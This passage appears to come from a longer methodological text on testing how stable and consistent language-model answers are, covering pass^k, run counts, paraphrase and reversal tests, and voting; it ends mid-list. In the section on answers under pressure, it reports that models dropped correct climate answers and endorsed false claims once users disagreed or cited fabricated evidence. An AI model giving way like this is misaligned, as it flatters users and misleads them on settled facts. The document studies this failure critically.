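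The last measure in the table, pass^k, is the probability that a model gets a question right in all of $k$ runs. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of agents that talk to users and operate software. If the model is right with probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent, then

$$\text{pass}^k=p^k$$

If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, it will get all eight of eight runs right only about 43% of the time, because $0.9^8\approx0.43$. This is different from pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ runs is right. For the same question, pass@8 is practically 100%.

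*ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that the simple power formula fails when runs are not independent. Suppose the model is always right on half of all days and right 80% of the time on the others. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so the formula predicts that eight runs will all be correct 43% of the time. If all eight runs happen on the same day, the actual figure is 58%.

Researchers usually estimate pass^k from $n$ runs with $c$ correct answers as

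$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass^$k$ is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only correct answers. *AgentWorld* (2026) calculates a pass^8 of 2.2% for an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. It presents this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but the figure is only an estimate from ten runs. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is about 17%.

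Ten runs are too few for a $k$ of 8, because the formula can then produce only four values (0%, 2.2%, 20% and 100%). Its estimates are right on average over many questions but nearly useless for a single one. Raising the observed share of correct runs to the eighth power instead gives estimates that are too high on average, at about 29% when the true value is 17%. For a single question, it is better to keep $k$ well below the number of runs.

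Over many questions, pass^k can distinguish models with similar average scores. Li and colleagues gave 18 models 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts per task.

| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks completed in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts, and it completed nearly half of the tasks all 20 times. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would almost never complete one 20 times in a row, so its failures were concentrated on the other tasks. Kimi-K3's average success rate was only nine percentage points lower, but the share of tasks it completed every time was 30 points lower.

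A steady average doesn't imply steady answers either. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a test in which models write formal specifications for software, average scores hardly changed from one full run to the next. Claude Opus 4.8 had an average success rate of 49.6% over four runs. It always succeeded on 24% of the tasks, always failed on 28%, and had mixed results on about half. A report of a repeat test should therefore give the counts for each question alongside the average.

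### How many runs are enough

If all the runs agree, the other verdict may simply be too rare to have turned up. When a model gives a minority verdict with probability $m$, the chance of missing it in all of $n$ runs is $(1-m)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest minority that is still compatible with $n$ identical answers at 95% confidence:

$$m=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Identical answers | Largest compatible share of the other verdict |
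|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even after ten identical answers, the model may still give the opposite verdict a quarter of the time. The table can also be used to plan a test. If the model gives a minority verdict 5% of the time, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing that verdict at least once. For larger numbers of runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit as the table.

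If the runs disagree, the evaluator needs a range for the true split. The Wilson interval suits small samples. If $\hat p$ is the observed share of one verdict and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 14 yes-answers and 6 no-answers, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of yes runs from about 48% to 85%. That share could be slightly below half, so the evaluator can't be confident that yes is the model's usual answer. The interval excludes an even split only if at least 15 of 20 runs give the same answer, or 9 of 10, or 60 of 100.

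The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts $z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives a margin of zero after ten identical answers, even though the model could still answer differently the next time.

Several researchers have looked for a number of runs that is always enough, and their answers vary. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) finds diminishing returns beyond 20 to 50 runs per prompt. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) settles on about 50. In the test behind that figure, the averages of subsets drawn from 5,000 ratings of one image varied less as the subsets grew.

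That spread shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so going from 50 runs to 200 halves it. Each extra run reduces it by less than the one before, but there is no number of runs at which the result becomes stable.

*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) arrives at 190 runs by a different method. The researchers repeatedly drew two samples from one pool of 300 answers and looked for the smallest sample size at which no comparison showed a significant difference. But two samples from the same pool will differ "significantly" about one time in twenty whatever their size, so this criterion provides little evidence of how many runs are necessary. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports a similar flaw in its first attempt. The researchers compared a running average with the average of all their runs, but the two are always equal at the last run, so the test could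 never fail.

The number of runs should depend on how often the evaluator can tolerate an opposite verdict. Ten runs are enough if one opposite verdict in four runs would be tolerable, but the evaluator needs about 60 if even one in twenty would be too many. The evaluator should fix the number in advance, because someone who stops as soon as the answers look steady will judge too many models to be steady.

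### The legal questions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme ran each question 20 times, which was enough to find a great deal of instability, even at a temperature of 0. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 verdicts were not all the same.

| Model | Unstable questions out of 500 | Share | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% | 53.9% |
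| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

These shares are minimums, because a verdict that a model gives 5% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of not appearing in 20 runs. The questions tested were ones on which judges had disagreed, so easier legal questions would probably produce less instability.

The models were mostly unstable on different questions. Only 24 questions divided all three, though chance would produce 11.5 if the models were unrelated. The correlations between the models' majority shares were low, between 0.12 and 0.18. One model's results are therefore a poor guide to which questions will divide another, and a company that changes its model has to repeat the test.

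A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had favoured opposite parties. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them, only that the model had weighed the arguments differently. One case concerned a state law that stopped lawyers and treatment centres from using certain criminal records to find clients. A restriction on commercial speech must be no more extensive than necessary, and the answers differed on whether this law met that standard, so some upheld it and others rejected it. GPT-4o's answers split 12 to 8, Claude's 11 to 9, and Gemini's 10 to 10.

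This makes the repeat test more valuable, because a lawyer who read only one of these answers would have found nothing wrong with it. It also limits what we can infer about the models from their instability. Where the law leaves room for judgement, both verdicts may be defensible, and the model's mistake is presenting one of them as settled.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also conclude that GPT-4o and Claude agreed with the courts slightly more often than chance, and Gemini less often than chance. They give each figure a margin of about one percentage point, calculated as if the 10,000 runs were independent, but 20 runs of one question mostly repeat each other.

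Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. For $M$ questions with $N$ runs each, let $\rho$ be the model's chance of success on a question, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over questions, and $\tau^2$ here the variance of $\rho$ between questions. The variance of the average score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)$$

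More runs shrink only the second term. Claude rarely changed its verdict, so 20 runs per question provided little more information about its accuracy than one run would have. If the 500 questions represent hard legal questions in general, Claude's margin of error is about four percentage points, and the other two models' margins are probably between three and four. So the evidence that any of the three did better or worse than a coin toss is weak.

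In a smaller test, o1 was unstable on 14 of 50 questions, or 28%, although its temperature was fixed at 1. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme calculate a 4% chance of seeing a difference this large from GPT-4o if the two models were equally stable. This is decent evidence that o1 is more stable, but it doesn't support their inference that o1 is 96% likely to be the more stable model.

### Customer feedback on newer models

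The models in the legal test date from 2024. In their study of customer comments, Bagal and colleagues also compared eight models current in 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model three questions about the same 100 comments, ten times each.

For matching themes by name, they fixed a similarity threshold of 0.82 for the main analysis. If two runs list $K_1$ and $K_2$ themes, of which $M$ match, their measure of change is

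$$\text{churn}=1-\frac{2M}{K_1+K_2}$$

If two lists of five themes have three matches, their churn is 0.4. Averaged over all pairs of runs, churn was 0.616 for Claude Fable 5, 0.706 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.877 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On average, then, each model changed more than half of its themes between runs.

The absolute values depend heavily on the matching rule. In a second set of runs on the same comments, Claude Fable 5 had a churn of 0.552. The same runs gave 0.357 with the loosest matching threshold and 0.812 with the strictest. An evaluator who picked the threshold after seeing the results could have reported either extreme.

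Bagal and colleagues also counted answers that broke the required format. Only 14 of Qwen 3.7 Plus's 30 answers were valid. They did not keep rerunning failed requests until they had ten valid answers. Doing so would have hidden how often the model's answers were unusable.

Another of their measures can give a misleadingly good score. The order of Claude Fable 5's themes appeared perfectly stable in the first test, but the calculation included only themes that occurred in both runs. The model kept the few shared themes in the same order and replaced most of the others.

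### A hundred runs per question

In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) propose a protocol with 100 runs per question. They wrote 100 questions based on university statistics courses and have so far tested 41. They gave each answer up to three points for completing the task, being accurate and providing code that runs. They measured instability as the standard deviation of the score, rescaled so that the maximum is 1.

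With GPT-4o at a temperature of 1, instability reached 0.99 for charts of medium difficulty and 1.00 for hard problems in supervised learning, which includes fitting regression models. A value that high means about half the runs got full marks and the other half got none. Lower values are harder to interpret because the scale rises steeply. A model that failed completely in 12% of runs and got full marks in the rest would have an instability of 0.65.

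The most useful results come from marking the parts of an answer separately, because a single overall mark doesn't show which parts are dependable. For one question about a hypothesis test, the model chose the right test in all 100 runs but stated the hypotheses clearly in only 73. For a regression question, it got accurate results in 92 runs but left out the p-value, which indicates statistical significance, in 51.

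Ni and colleagues ran these tests between March and June 2025 on four OpenAI models that now have successors, and they don't claim that the figures apply to newer models.

When the total number of runs is fixed, running each question 100 times means testing fewer questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on half of all possible questions and 50% on the others, and the evaluator can do 1,000 runs. By the formula from Milletarì and Kundu, 1,000 questions with one run each estimate the average success rate with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. With 100 questions and ten runs each, the standard error is 2.4 points, and with ten questions and 100 runs each, it is 6.5 points. But one run per question can't show whether any verdict changes between runs. Testing more questions is therefore better for comparing models on average, but someone who has to act on the answer to one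 question should use the runs to repeat that question.

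## Testing reworded, reversed and challenged questions

Repeating a question in the same words measures how stable a model's answer is, but it can miss contradictions that appear when the question is asked another way, such as in another language. For *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025), Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a short story and asked whether its main character knew how to ride a bike. At the same temperature, the model answered yes in all 20 English runs and no in all 20 Japanese runs.

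A rule applies to the thing someone asks about, so it should hold however they word the question. In "The key to the cabinets are on the table", the verb should agree with "key" whether someone asks if the sentence is correct or if it contains a mistake. A person who knows the agreement rule will answer no to the first question and yes to the second. If a model gives incompatible answers, something other than the sentence's grammar is influencing them.

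Four tests look for such conflicts.

| Test | First question | Second question | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Is this sentence grammatically correct? | Does this sentence follow the rules of English grammar? | One yes and one no |
| Reversal | Is this sentence correct? | Is this sentence incorrect? | Two yeses or two noes |
| Another language | Is 91 a prime number? | 91 est-il un nombre premier ? | A yes and a "non", or a no and a "oui" |
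| Self-assessment | Name a prime number above 90 (the model names 91) | Is 91 a prime number? | A no |

### One sentence in three wordings

In this invented example, an evaluator asks a model questions about the ungrammatical sentence with the key and the cabinets, each in ten new sessions, and gets these answers.

| Question | Yes | No | Runs that accept the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sentence grammatically correct? | 8 | 2 | 8 |
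| Does this sentence follow the rules of English grammar? | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Is this sentence grammatically incorrect? | 9 | 1 | 1 |

Before scoring the answers, the evaluator converts each yes or no into a verdict on the sentence, as shown in the last column. A yes to the third question means the model rejects the sentence, so nine yes answers mean the model accepts it in only one run.

The evaluator then has to check whether the differences between wordings are larger than chance would produce. If two wordings have acceptance shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ over $n$ runs each, the standard error of the difference is

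$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The difference between the original question and its paraphrase is 0.1, with a standard error of 0.19, so there is no sign that the paraphrase mattered. The difference between the original and the reversed question is 0.7, with a standard error of 0.16, which is far too large to be due to chance.

A model without a yes-bias would say yes to "Is it correct?" about as often as it says no to "Is it incorrect?", so its two shares of yes-answers would add up to about 1. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are those shares, a simple measure of the bias is

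$$B=y_1+y_2-1$$

The yes-bias score adds the shares of yes-answers to the two opposite questions and subtracts 1. It is 1 for a model that always says yes and −1 for one that always says no. Here it is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7, a strong yes-bias. The model accepts the sentence in 80% of its answers to the original question and 10% of its answers to the reversed one. Averaging these shares removes most of the bias and gives 45%, so the model has hardly any view of the sentence. In the paraphrase test, it answered yes in 15 of 20 runs, which alone would have suggested that it firmly accepts the sentence.

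A score of zero on this measure doesn't show that the model's answers are accurate, because guessing would also score about zero. The reversal test also can't detect a model that accepts too many incorrect sentences, because answering yes to "Is it correct?" and no to "Is it incorrect?" is consistent even when both answers are wrong. The models in the M-GATE study tended to accept sentences with errors, even when that meant answering no.

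### Correct in every wording

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran the paraphrase test on 13 models with nearly 2,800 questions. The questions came from two sets that test factual knowledge, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500. The models included GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and several sizes of Qwen 3, none of which was among the strongest models of 2026.

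GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers filtered them in three steps. First, they discarded any paraphrase if the words it shared with the original made up 80% or more of the shorter text. Next, they had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information as the original. A separate program then checked whether the original and the paraphrase implied each other. After the filtering, people compared about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92 to 98% of them, depending on the question set, asked the same thing.

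The researchers used deterministic decoding so that random sampling would not affect the comparison, though the output of hosted models such as GPT-4.1 can still vary a little.

Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points between the original wording and the full set of wordings, but results on individual questions changed much more. Qwen-3 1.7B got 16.9% of the TruthfulQA questions right in their original wording, and the same percentage when scored by its majority answer across wordings. The two scores matched because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The original and majority answers got different marks on 23.1% of the questions.

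For every model, the share of questions answered correctly in all wordings, $S$, was lower than ordinary accuracy. Two published figures give limits for $S$, namely accuracy on the original wording, $A$, and the share of questions with mixed results across wordings, $M$. The share $S$ is at most $1-M$, because a question with mixed results wasn't answered correctly in every wording. It is at least $A-M$, because any question the model answered correctly in the original wording was either answered correctly in every wording or had mixed results.

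$$A-M\le S\le 1-M$$

The table applies these limits to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Correct in the original wording | Mixed results across wordings | Correct in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 15.1% | 79–85% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 16.4% | 78–84% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 94.2% | 16.5% | 78–84% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 93.2% | 20.8% | 72–79% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 62.7% | 47.6% | 15–52% |

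Even GPT-4.1 lost at least nine percentage points when it had to answer every wording of a question correctly. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, but neither size nor reasoning made the models fully consistent.

Faulty paraphrases could account for part of this gap. If a question has five paraphrases and each has a 4% chance of changing the meaning, about 18% of the sets will contain at least one altered question, which is roughly the share of GSM8K questions on which GPT-4.1 had mixed results. All 13 models also had lower average accuracy across wordings of the GSM8K questions than on the originals. The losses ranged only from 3.3 to 6.4 points, although some models were far better at mathematics than others. We would expect such similar losses if some paraphrases had dropped a necessary detail, but they could also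 mean that the models had seen the original problems in training. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check with several judges left their conclusions unchanged, which makes faulty paraphrases less likely to be the main cause.

The researchers also counted the questions that a model answered correctly in at least one wording, and they treat this count as a measure of what the model knows but can't reliably retrieve. The count overstates this knowledge, because each extra wording gives the model another chance to guess correctly. A model that guesses at random on yes/no questions would get at least one of six wordings right 98% of the time.

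One proposed remedy is to have the model paraphrase a question before answering it. On SimpleQA, six of seven models then gave more correct answers, but often far more wrong ones too. GPT-3.5 declined to answer much less often, so its correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of the total and its incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. The answers it did give became less reliable, with about 15% correct, down from 19%.

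### Ten versions of an instruction

Rewording can also affect whether a model does what a user asks. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models for this in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They used IFEval, a test of 541 instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. They gave each instruction ten related versions, which they call cousin prompts, and counted a success only if the model followed all ten.

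GPT-5, the most reliable model in the study, followed 95.9% of the original instructions but scored about 78% on the stricter measure, a relative drop of 18.3%. The relative drop was 54.7% for a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B. The ranking of models also changed, with Gemma-3-IT-27B placing 17th on the original instructions and 7th on the stricter measure.

Some versions change the request instead of just rewording it. For example, one original instruction is to write a blog post about sleep of at least 400 words. One version rephrases the instruction but keeps that limit, another adds a harmless request about paragraph spacing, and a third changes the length to around 450 words. A model that succeeds at 400 words and fails at 450 hasn't contradicted itself. The test is therefore better for checking whether a product can handle a type of request than whether its answers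 about one fact agree.

Like pass^k, a score that requires success on all ten versions would be lower than the success rate on a single version even if wording made no difference. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of success on each version, it would have scored 66%. It scored 78%, so its failures were concentrated on certain instructions. To isolate the effect of wording, an evaluator should also run the original instruction ten times and compare the two scores.

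In a smaller experiment, Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 48 instructions with a word limit, varying the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail, even though the task had become, if anything, slightly easier, because any text that meets the 600-word limit also meets the 610-word limit.

### The same question in another language

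Translating a question changes nearly every word, so it severely tests whether the answer depends on the wording. On factual questions, models tend to do worse in languages with less online text. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London (UCL) presented *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report on this and other weaknesses. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that the researchers tested five models in 13 languages.

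*AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026), a republished UN news story, reports average accuracy of 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. If the questions were the same in each language, at least 10% of them had a different result in Swahili than in English. The causes of climate change are the same whatever language the question is in, so these differences are errors.

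The difference Mizumoto and colleagues found in the bike story is less clearly an error. Between June and September 2024, they tested chat products with several stories about knowing how to do something. In one, a person who has never skied studies skiing from books and videos. In another, a person artificially gains the ability to sing well, without practice. The bike story is a counterpart to the singing story. The researchers distinguish four types of inconsistency, and all four occurred in their tests.

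| Type | What conflicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Answers to the same question | Gemini said yes to the skiing story in Japanese in 5 of 10 runs |
| Question-type | Answers to questions of the same kind | In English, Gemini always said no to the singing story and yes to the bike story |
| Cross-linguistic | Answers in different languages | Copilot always said yes to the singing story in English and no in Japanese |
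| Mutual | Answers from different models | In English, Copilot always said yes to the singing story and ChatGPT-4o always said no |

Plain inconsistency is a lack of stability, while question-type and cross-linguistic inconsistency are a lack of consistency. Mutual inconsistency is a difference between two products, so it does not show whether either one is stable or consistent on its own. But Copilot and ChatGPT-4o both ran on GPT-4o, so their opposite answers must come from something the two companies had added or changed.

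"Always" in the table means in all five runs, which is weak evidence. Five identical answers are compatible with a model that gives the other verdict up to 45% of the time. The 20 runs per language with the bike story are stronger evidence.

People disagree about these stories too, depending on their language. In an earlier survey by Mizumoto, 68% of Japanese speakers but only 19% of English speakers said the person with the books and videos knew how to ski. For the singer, 79% of English speakers but only 17% of Japanese speakers said yes. Mizumoto and colleagues think the usual translations are correct but the concepts differ. A linguistic analysis they cite connects the Japanese expressions with how one ought to do something, and the English phrase more with being able to do it.

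Developers therefore have to choose between a model that matches how people use each language, but contradicts itself between languages, and one that gives the same answer in both, but goes against most speakers of one. An evaluator should find out whether speakers of the two languages agree before treating a difference between the model's answers as a fault.

### Asking a model to judge its own answer

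Many products have a model check its own work, so it matters whether the model applies the same standard when it checks as when it writes. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this with ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked a model to produce something with a certain property, then asked the same model whether the result had it. In one test, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was the right answer, and then solve it.

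The study covers 3,951 such cases and 491 concepts. Because it is easier to agree by luck on a yes/no question than on one with several options, the researchers adjusted each agreement rate $C$ for the rate expected by chance, $p_{\text{ch}}$:

$$C_{\text{adj}}=\frac{C-p_{\text{ch}}}{1-p_{\text{ch}}}$$

A score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On a yes/no test, 80% agreement becomes 0.60.

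The models averaged 0.89 when asked to give a valid example of a concept and 0.60 when asked to list several. The gap between individual models was much larger. When asked to name something that was not an example of a concept and then judge that answer, GPT-5 scored 0.91 and Mistral Large scored −0.44, which is worse than chance.

One failure involved the six-yard line on a football pitch. Gemini 2.5 described the line as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important. When the researchers asked whether the line had all of these attributes, it answered no. The two answers conflict, but the test doesn't show which is wrong.

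Some of these conflicts arise only because answers vary from run to run. Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 cases five times each, and on average 92.3% of a case's runs gave that case's most common result. A single failed self-check is therefore weak evidence of a lasting conflict.

Passing a self-check is also weak evidence that a model's answers are reliable. The researchers measured how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, and compared this with the model's consistency score. More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for medical exam scores. An increase of 0.1 in the consistency score was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

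The finding comes from comparing only ten models with one another. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes involving that concept. The link also became much weaker when the researchers removed a test of whether a model would endorse an answer with incomplete reasoning. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from a tendency to answer affirmatively. This tendency might explain much of the result, because a model that approves whatever it reads would look consistent on many checks and would also approve its own medical mistakes.

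An evaluator can check for this tendency by including answers with known errors among those the model judges. If the model approves the wrong answers as often as its own correct ones, its approval is not evidence that an answer is correct.

### Answers that change under pressure

For the climate report, researchers also challenged 15 models after correct answers, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and fabricated evidence. Global Issues reports that every model gave way, and that some came to endorse false claims, such as that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to Heath.

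When users disagreed with the models, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 points from close to 90%, which suggests that the models abandoned somewhat more than a third of their correct answers. Roughly eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* treats this figure as a share of all answers, saying that the models "moved away from correct climate facts eight out of 10 times" when users mildly disagreed. If they had abandoned eight in ten of their correct answers, accuracy would have fallen by about 70 points, twice the reported drop.

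This tendency to agree with the user is called sycophancy. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* reports that the researchers trace it partly to training that rewards responses users find agreeable. Preference alignment could cause sycophancy if people tend to prefer responses that agree with them.

If a model calls 91 prime and a user points out that 91 is 7 times 13, the model should change its answer, because that fact settles the question. An objection without a reason, such as "I don't think that's right", is some evidence of a mistake, since people object to wrong answers more often than to right ones, but it usually isn't enough to justify changing the answer. Suppose a model gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and users object to 10% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. They will object to nine right answers and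 five wrong ones, so an answer that draws an objection is still more likely to be right than wrong. The model should therefore check its work, but change its answer only if it finds a mistake.

Giving way to fabricated evidence is a different failure. If a user cites an invented study on an obscure point, the model may be unable to check it, so it is reasonable for the model to move somewhat towards the user's view, but not when the point is as well established as the role of carbon dioxide.

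The researchers challenged only correct answers, so a model made an error whenever it changed its verdict. Their test doesn't measure how often disagreement would have led the models to fix wrong answers. An evaluator who knows the right answers should therefore challenge both correct and incorrect ones. The table shows two invented models that each start with 80 right answers to 100 yes/no questions.

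| Model | Right answers it abandons | Wrong answers it fixes | Right answers after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way regardless | 24 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 62 |
| Checks its work | 4 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 88 |

The model in the top row changes 30% of its answers whether they are right or wrong, so it is responding to the user's challenge and not to the facts. A model that never changed an answer would finish with 80 right. It would resist pressure to drop its right answers, but it would also keep its wrong answers when a user corrected them.

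A user who doesn't know the right answer can still test the model by doubting whichever answer it gives. If it changes from yes to no when the user doubts the yes, and back to yes when the user doubts the no, its answer depends on the user's last remark. The user can also ask the model to name the error in its earlier answer, since a specific error can be checked, unlike an apology. The user should also run a control that replaces the disagreement with a neutral request to answer again. An unstable model will change some of its answers anyway, and only the extra changes are due to the disagreement.

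### When the question is at fault

Two different answers count against a model only if they can't both be right. A small change in wording can change the question enough that both are right. "Can the tenant end the lease?" and "Can the tenant end the lease early?" look like paraphrases, but a contract may let the tenant leave at the end of the term and not before. Someone who didn't write the paraphrases should compare each pair of questions before anyone sees the model's answers, because a reader who knows the answers differ will be tempted to find a difference in the questions.

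Reversed questions can fail in a similar way when the two opposites don't cover every case. A model that answers no to both "Is this a good policy?" and "Is this a bad policy?" has not contradicted itself, because a policy can be neither. The test works for "correct" and "incorrect", at least when a sentence clearly follows or breaks a rule, because the sentence must then be one or the other.

Ambiguous questions produce conflicting answers, and the conflict disappears once the evaluator makes the meaning clear. For example, a model asked whether Anna had the telescope in "Anna saw the man with the telescope" might say yes to one wording of the question and no to another, and each answer fits one reading of the sentence. If the conflict goes away when the evaluator adds that Anna was looking through the telescope, the ambiguity caused it. "Is this sentence grammatical?" is also ambiguous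 when linguists and ordinary speakers apply different standards, which the evaluator can fix by stating which standard to use.

Some questions have no single right answer, however much detail is added. For example, speakers of the same language may disagree about whether the singer in the story knows how to sing. As with the disputed legal questions, the model errs if it presents either answer as settled, so the evaluator should record whether each answer mentions the disagreement.

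## What agreement among answers says about their correctness

When someone asks a model the same question many times, one answer usually comes up more often than the others. People naturally trust an answer more when nine runs in ten give it, but how much more they should trust it depends on whether the model's mistakes vary from run to run or repeat.

### What a vote can remove

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly with probability $p$ in each run, and each run is a fresh session. If an odd number of runs, $n$, vote on the answer, the majority is right with probability

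$$P(\text{majority right})=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

| One run is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

Voting removes random error by discarding the answers that differ from the model's most frequent one. If the most frequent answer is wrong, the discarded answers were the correct ones, so voting makes the result worse, as it did for the ungrammatical sentences in the 2023 grammar experiment. Like lowering the temperature, voting can't raise a score above the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is right.

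When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win a vote without a majority. If a model gives the right number in 40% of runs and each of six wrong numbers in 10%, the right number will almost always win a vote among 40 runs. On a yes/no question, the other 60% of runs would all give the same wrong answer, which would usually win.

Ten identical answers from a model are also much weaker evidence than the same answer from ten people. Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 yes/no questions correctly every time, answers ten wrongly every time, and is right half the time on the last ten. A single answer is right 85% of the time. The last ten questions hardly ever produce ten identical answers, so a unanimous answer is right about 89% of the time (80 cases out of 90). A hundred identical answers would still be right only 89% of the time. But if ten people were each right 85% of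 the time and made unrelated mistakes, their unanimous answer would be wrong less than once in 30 million cases. The model's runs all draw on the same probabilities, so when those favour the wrong answer, every run is likely to give it.

### Voting on the results of reasoning

The best-known voting method is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced for questions that take several steps to answer. Despite its name, it compares answers to one identical question, so it relies on stability and not on consistency. It has three steps:

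1. Show the model a few worked examples with their reasoning, followed by the new question.
2. Sample many answers, so that the reasoning takes different routes.
3. Ignore the reasoning and take the final answer that occurs most often.

In one test question, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to work out the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled answers reached the correct 25 miles, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45. The method is based on the idea that sound reasoning tends to lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones.

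The table compares greedy decoding with a vote among 40 samples. GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems, and each question in the other two tests has only two possible answers.

| Test | Model | Greedy decoding | Majority of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GSM8K | LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | PaLM-540B | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | LaMDA-137B | 65.4% | 67.8% |
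| Coin flips | UL2-20B | 50.4% | 50.5% |

LaMDA got most of the mathematics problems wrong, yet voting raised its score by more than ten points. Voting probably helped because the wrong answers were scattered, so the right answer could win with less than half of the votes. LaMDA gained much less on StrategyQA's yes/no questions. UL2 did no better than chance at saying whether a coin was still heads up after several flips, and voting among 40 answers didn't improve its accuracy.

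Wang and colleagues also found that the share of runs agreeing with the majority answer was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, so low agreement was a useful warning there. Someone who can see the answers but not the model's probabilities loses little by counting votes. When the researchers weighted each PaLM answer by its length-adjusted probability, the score was 74.1%, almost the same as with a plain count. The model gave its right and wrong solutions similar probabilities.

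However, a vote on final answers doesn't check the reasoning behind them. PaLM's samples correctly answered that Albany, Georgia, is not the largest Albany in the United States, but one of them used inaccurate population figures in its reasoning.

These models are from 2022 or earlier. More recently, Faghih and colleagues found that voting sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, although they took votes across different wordings of a question rather than repeated runs. On GSM8K, where most of their 13 models did well, the majority answer was more accurate than the average across wordings for every model, by 2 to 5 percentage points. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that the models mostly got wrong, voting helped only GPT-4.1, the highest-scoring model, and by just one point. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because on SimpleQA the researchers took the majority of the marks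 (correct, incorrect or not attempted) rather than of the answers, so all wrong answers counted together even if no two were the same.

### Comparing a text with other samples

A biography or a report contains many claims, so there is no single final answer to vote on. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, developed a method that checks such a text one sentence at a time:

1. The model writes the text at a temperature of 0.
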